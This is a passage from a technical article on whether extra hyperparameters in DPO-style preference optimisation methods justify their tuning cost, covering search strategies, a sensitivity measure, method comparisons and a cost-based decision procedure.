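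Rankings on the chat benchmarks correlated fairly well with one another, with averages from 0.47 to 0.84 across the Qwen3 sizes. Rankings on the fixed-answer tests hardly correlated, as expected, since those tests measure different abilities. Replacing the Qwen judge with a Gemma one left the combined chat ranking nearly unchanged from 1.7B upwards. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the AlpacaEval 2 ranking correlated negatively with each of the other three chat rankings. A team that tunes only on AlpacaEval 2, like the one in the running example, could therefore choose a value that ranks low on the other chat benchmarks.

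### What this implies for an added hyperparameter

Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO, so their results don't show whether SimPO's γ or α-DPO's α transfers better than β does. They do suggest that published defaults, including DPO's own, should be tested on each new model or dataset. If a team copied β and the learning rate from another paper, tuning them may gain much more than 1.3 points, and the team should do that before considering a variant.

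The new hyperparameter may also change the best values of the learning rate and β. If it does, the team needs to retune all three together, which takes closer to the full search of 45 runs than the five needed to tune the new hyperparameter alone.

### Cheaper searches

Random search draws each configuration at random from the allowed ranges. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one configuration in the best fraction q is

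$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

This gives 14 runs for the best fifth and 29 for the best tenth, however many hyperparameters there are. An added hyperparameter that hardly matters therefore adds almost no runs to the search, because every run also uses a new learning rate and a new β. If it matters a lot, good configurations may make up a smaller share of the range, which would make the search longer.

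Partial runs offer a more predictable saving. The team could train all 45 configurations for 30% of the full length, then finish only the best nine. That is equivalent to 45 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.7, or about 20 full runs. At 4B on Dolci, it would save about 2,500 H100-hours, though the team would have to evaluate 54 models instead of 45. Stopping much earlier is risky because, on UltraFeedback at 1.7B, the correlation between the early and final chat rankings was only 0.08 after about 20% of training, rising to 0.72 by 30%.

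Adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next configuration. Mahadik and colleagues simulated several such methods on surfaces fitted to their Qwen3 results. With a budget of about 16 full runs, one of them, CQR, beat random search on all four types of surface, but only by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations in the average chat score. With a budget of two runs, no method beat random search. CQR starts with five random trials, so a team with nine runs would get little use from it. The simulations also ignored the resources needed for evaluation, although in practice the team has to score each model before the method can use the result.

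### Reasons to add a hyperparameter

An extra hyperparameter can be worth having if it separates two effects that the baseline ties together. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, argues that β does this in DPO. With a separate weight κ for the reference model, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \kappa \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

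(Cho's own symbol is γ, which already stands for SimPO's margin.) Ordinary DPO sets κ equal to β.

Two reference models can rank every pair of answers the same way even if one is more confident and has log-ratios twice as large. Because their preferences are the same, Cho thinks training should end in about the same place with either. But DPO requires a gap between the two answers that is twice as wide with the more confident reference. Halving κ restores the original loss, whereas changing β alone can't, because β also scales the term for the model being trained.

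Cho's further argument, that DPO learns mainly from pairs the reference model already ranks correctly, is less convincing. Cho derives it from a hinge loss, which is exactly zero when training starts from the reference model, and says that the ordinary DPO loss is also close to zero at that point. The ordinary loss actually starts at 0.69, and every pair starts with the same weight of 0.5. Correctly ranked pairs start with more weight only when κ is larger than β. With β = 0.1 and κ = 0.2, a pair's starting weight is 0.88 if the reference log-ratio is 20 in favour of the right answer, and 0.12 if it is 20 in favour of the wrong one.

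The post has no experiments, so the case for κ is still only theoretical. It would be easy to test, because κ = β reproduces DPO and a team could start by comparing that setting with κ = β/2 and κ = 0. There is some precedent for adding a parameter, since ORPO and ASFT improved when Gorbatovski and colleagues gave them the β they lacked. But in the comparison by Spangher and colleagues, a second weight that largely duplicated an existing one usually worked best when set to zero.

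An added hyperparameter can also make the others easier to set. To check this, a team can plot the score against β for the baseline, then again for the variant with its new hyperparameter fixed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends looking at how flat such a curve is. The wider the range over which the score stays near its maximum, the easier it is for users to find a good value. SimPO may have a flatter curve than DPO, since typical SimPO configurations beat typical DPO ones in Ahrabian and colleagues' search.

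A variant is easiest to justify when one default value works on many models, because users then don't need to search for one. Neither SimPO's γ nor α-DPO's α has such a default, since the chosen values of both varied between setups.

### Methods that adapt or remove hyperparameters

Some methods are designed to avoid the hyperparameter search. The next table uses the search ranges and training times that Liao and colleagues report for their own method, RMiPO, and the methods they compare it with. The last column gives the number of hyperparameter combinations multiplied by the training time on four GPUs, for a single learning rate.

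| Method | Hyperparameters in the loss | Combinations in the search | Hours per run | GPU-hours for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | 3 | about 8 | 96 |
| SimPO | β, γ | 24 | 6.2 | 590 |
| α-DPO | β, γ, α | 24 | about 10 | 960 |
| β-DPO | starting β, α, ρ | 24 | about 8 | 770 |
| ε-DPO | starting β, ε | 3 | about 8 | 96 |
| SimPER | none | 1 | 6.9 | 28 |
| RMiPO | β and two bounds, all fixed | 1 | 6.8 | 27 |

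β-DPO adjusts β during training according to how strongly the model already favours the preferred answer. It needs one setting, α, for the strength of that adjustment and another, ρ, for filtering out unusual pairs. So a method meant to make β less critical has eight times as many combinations to search as DPO. ε-DPO adds a setting too, but its search is no larger than DPO's because the starting β stays fixed.

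SimPER really does remove the hyperparameters from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right) + \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)$$

Each term is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives an answer's tokens. Only the learning rate and other general training settings remain to be tuned. In Liao and colleagues' table, SimPER beats α-DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups, by 0.6 to 5.5 points. The comparison has the weaknesses already noted for that table, but nothing in it suggests that a method needs an extra hyperparameter to score well. Liao and colleagues report, without figures, that SimPER trained less stably in their experience.

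RMiPO's margin shrinks as the preferred answer's advantage in pointwise mutual information grows. This quantity measures how much the prompt raises the probability of an answer. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that RMiPO removes the need for tuning without reducing the number of settings. Its two bounds are the ends of SimPO's search range for γ, so RMiPO relies on tuning that Meng and colleagues had done on the same kinds of model.

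Users must also choose the curve by which the margin shrinks. Replacing the exponential curve with a straight line lowered the win rate by 1.2 points on both Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a cosine curve lowered it by 2.6. These differences may be mostly noise. But if they are real, the choice of curve changed the win rate by about as much as the gain in the running example, and a count of hyperparameters would not include that choice.

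### A measure of sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to measure how much a method depends on tuning. They first rescale the scores in each environment, or task, so that the 5th percentile of all results becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. With Γ(e, h) as the rescaled score of configuration h in environment e, the sensitivity is

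$$\Phi = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)}_{A} \;-\; \underbrace{\max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)}_{F}$$

A is the average score when the team tunes separately for each environment. F is the average score of the single configuration that does best across all environments. If one configuration is best in every environment, Φ is zero.

Adkins and colleagues tested PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and six modifications of it on five simulated robots, using 625 configurations with 200 runs each. None of the modifications clearly improved performance while reducing sensitivity. The three that rescale PPO's advantage estimates (how much better an action is than the average one) all improved the tuned score but also raised sensitivity. For two of these, sensitivity rose more than the tuned score, so the score of the best shared configuration (F = A − Φ) fell.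 These two changes would therefore help people who tune for each task but hurt those who don't.

For preference optimisation, each environment would be a base model together with a preference dataset. Suppose the team in the running example repeats its search on a second base model and gets these win rates:

| Method | First model | Second model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, tuned for each model | 40.0% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
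| DPO, best shared configuration | 39.4% | 29.6% | 34.5% |
| Variant, tuned for each model | 41.3% | 31.3% | 36.3% |
| Variant, best shared configuration | 39.5% | 29.1% | 34.3% |

In unscaled points, DPO's sensitivity is 0.5 and the variant's is 2.0. The variant scores 1.3 points higher than DPO when people tune on each model, but 0.2 points lower when they keep one configuration.

Adkins and colleagues also count how many hyperparameters a user has to tune per environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. If only the new hyperparameter needs retuning, a user with a new model can keep the shared learning rate and β and train five models instead of 45.

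Noise raises the measured sensitivity because A uses the best noisy score in every environment. Suppose five settings are equally good and each score has the 1.22 points of unshared noise used earlier. With four environments and one run per setting, selection gain would raise A by 1.4 points and F by 0.7, so Φ would be 0.7 when its true value is zero. Trying more settings would raise Φ further. Adkins and colleagues largely avoid this by averaging many runs. A team that can't do that should choose configurations on one set of prompts and calculate both A and F on another. The choice of environments also affects Φ, since adding easy ones can make any method look less sensitive.

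### A decision procedure

To decide whether to adopt the variant, a team needs to know its gain at the default, its gain after tuning, and how much DPO would gain from the same extra compute.

1. Train the variant at its published default, using the same preference pairs and seed as the tuned DPO model, and compare the two on held-out prompts. If most of the promised gain is already there, no search is necessary.
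2. If it isn't, price the search on the team's own model, including evaluation. Multiply the price by the number of times the team expects to repeat the search.
3. Before paying for the full search, try a smaller one, with an equal number of extra runs for DPO and separate prompts for choosing the winners and comparing them. The difference between the winners is what the new hyperparameter adds.
4. Compare that difference with the price.

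If one value of the new hyperparameter turns the variant into DPO, as α = 0 turns α-DPO into SimPO, the default in the first step should be the value the variant's paper recommends.

The formula for the real benefit of tuning gives an estimate of how much DPO would gain from more runs. If the true scores of randomly chosen DPO configurations have a standard deviation of 1 point, going from 9 to 45 configurations would improve the chosen model by about 0.5 points. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would improve by about 2.0. So if the variant's 1.3-point lead comes from comparing 45 variant runs with 9 DPO runs, giving DPO 45 runs as well could reduce the lead to 0.8 points or put DPO ahead.

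For a developer training one 4B model on UltraFeedback, at the prices above, nine DPO runs cost about $550, one run of the variant at its default costs about $60, and the 36 extra runs for a full search cost $2,200. The default is worth trying. The developer needs to know only which of the two finished models is better, which requires neither the many seeds needed to compare the methods nor a statistically significant result. If both models cost the same to use, it is sensible to choose the one with the higher held-out score, and a wrong choice between such similar models does little harm. The full search is harder to justify, since 36 more DPO runs might gain as much.

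If the same developer retrains every month on new data or a new base model, the extra 36 runs cost about $26,000 a year. The landscape study suggests that last month's best values may not work this month, so the developer can't count on paying for the search only once. The decision then depends on how well the variant performs at a fixed default. The developer could test this on four past versions of the model, with six matched seeds per method on each. These 48 runs would cost about $2,900 and would be enough to detect an average gain of 1.3 points across those four versions, if the seed standard deviation is 1.5 points. They would be weaker evidence about future versions. If the true gain varies by two points from one version to the next, the four-version average has a standard error of at least one point as an estimate of the gain on the next version.

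For a very widely used model, even a gain well below one point could justify the cost of the extra search. With a 14B model trained on Dolci, that search costs about $22,000, and confirming the gain with 22 fresh runs per method costs another $27,000. If the model gives a billion answers a year and users share the judge's 51.3% preference for the variant, the net improvement is 26 million answers, at about 0.2 cents each.

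The developer of such a model has more reason to worry about whether the gain is real and what else changes. At 8B, the best learning rate for fixed-answer tests was ten times the best one for chat, so tuning for a chat benchmark could weaken the model's mathematics or factual knowledge. The same effort might also improve the model more if spent elsewhere. On GSM8K, Li's 1.5B model scored 8.9 points higher with reinforcement learning than with DPO, though that advantage disappeared on harder mathematics.

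For models much larger than 14B, each run takes more compute, and a search on a small model may give the wrong values because hyperparameters transfer poorly between model sizes. Partial runs of the large model are a safer way to save compute.
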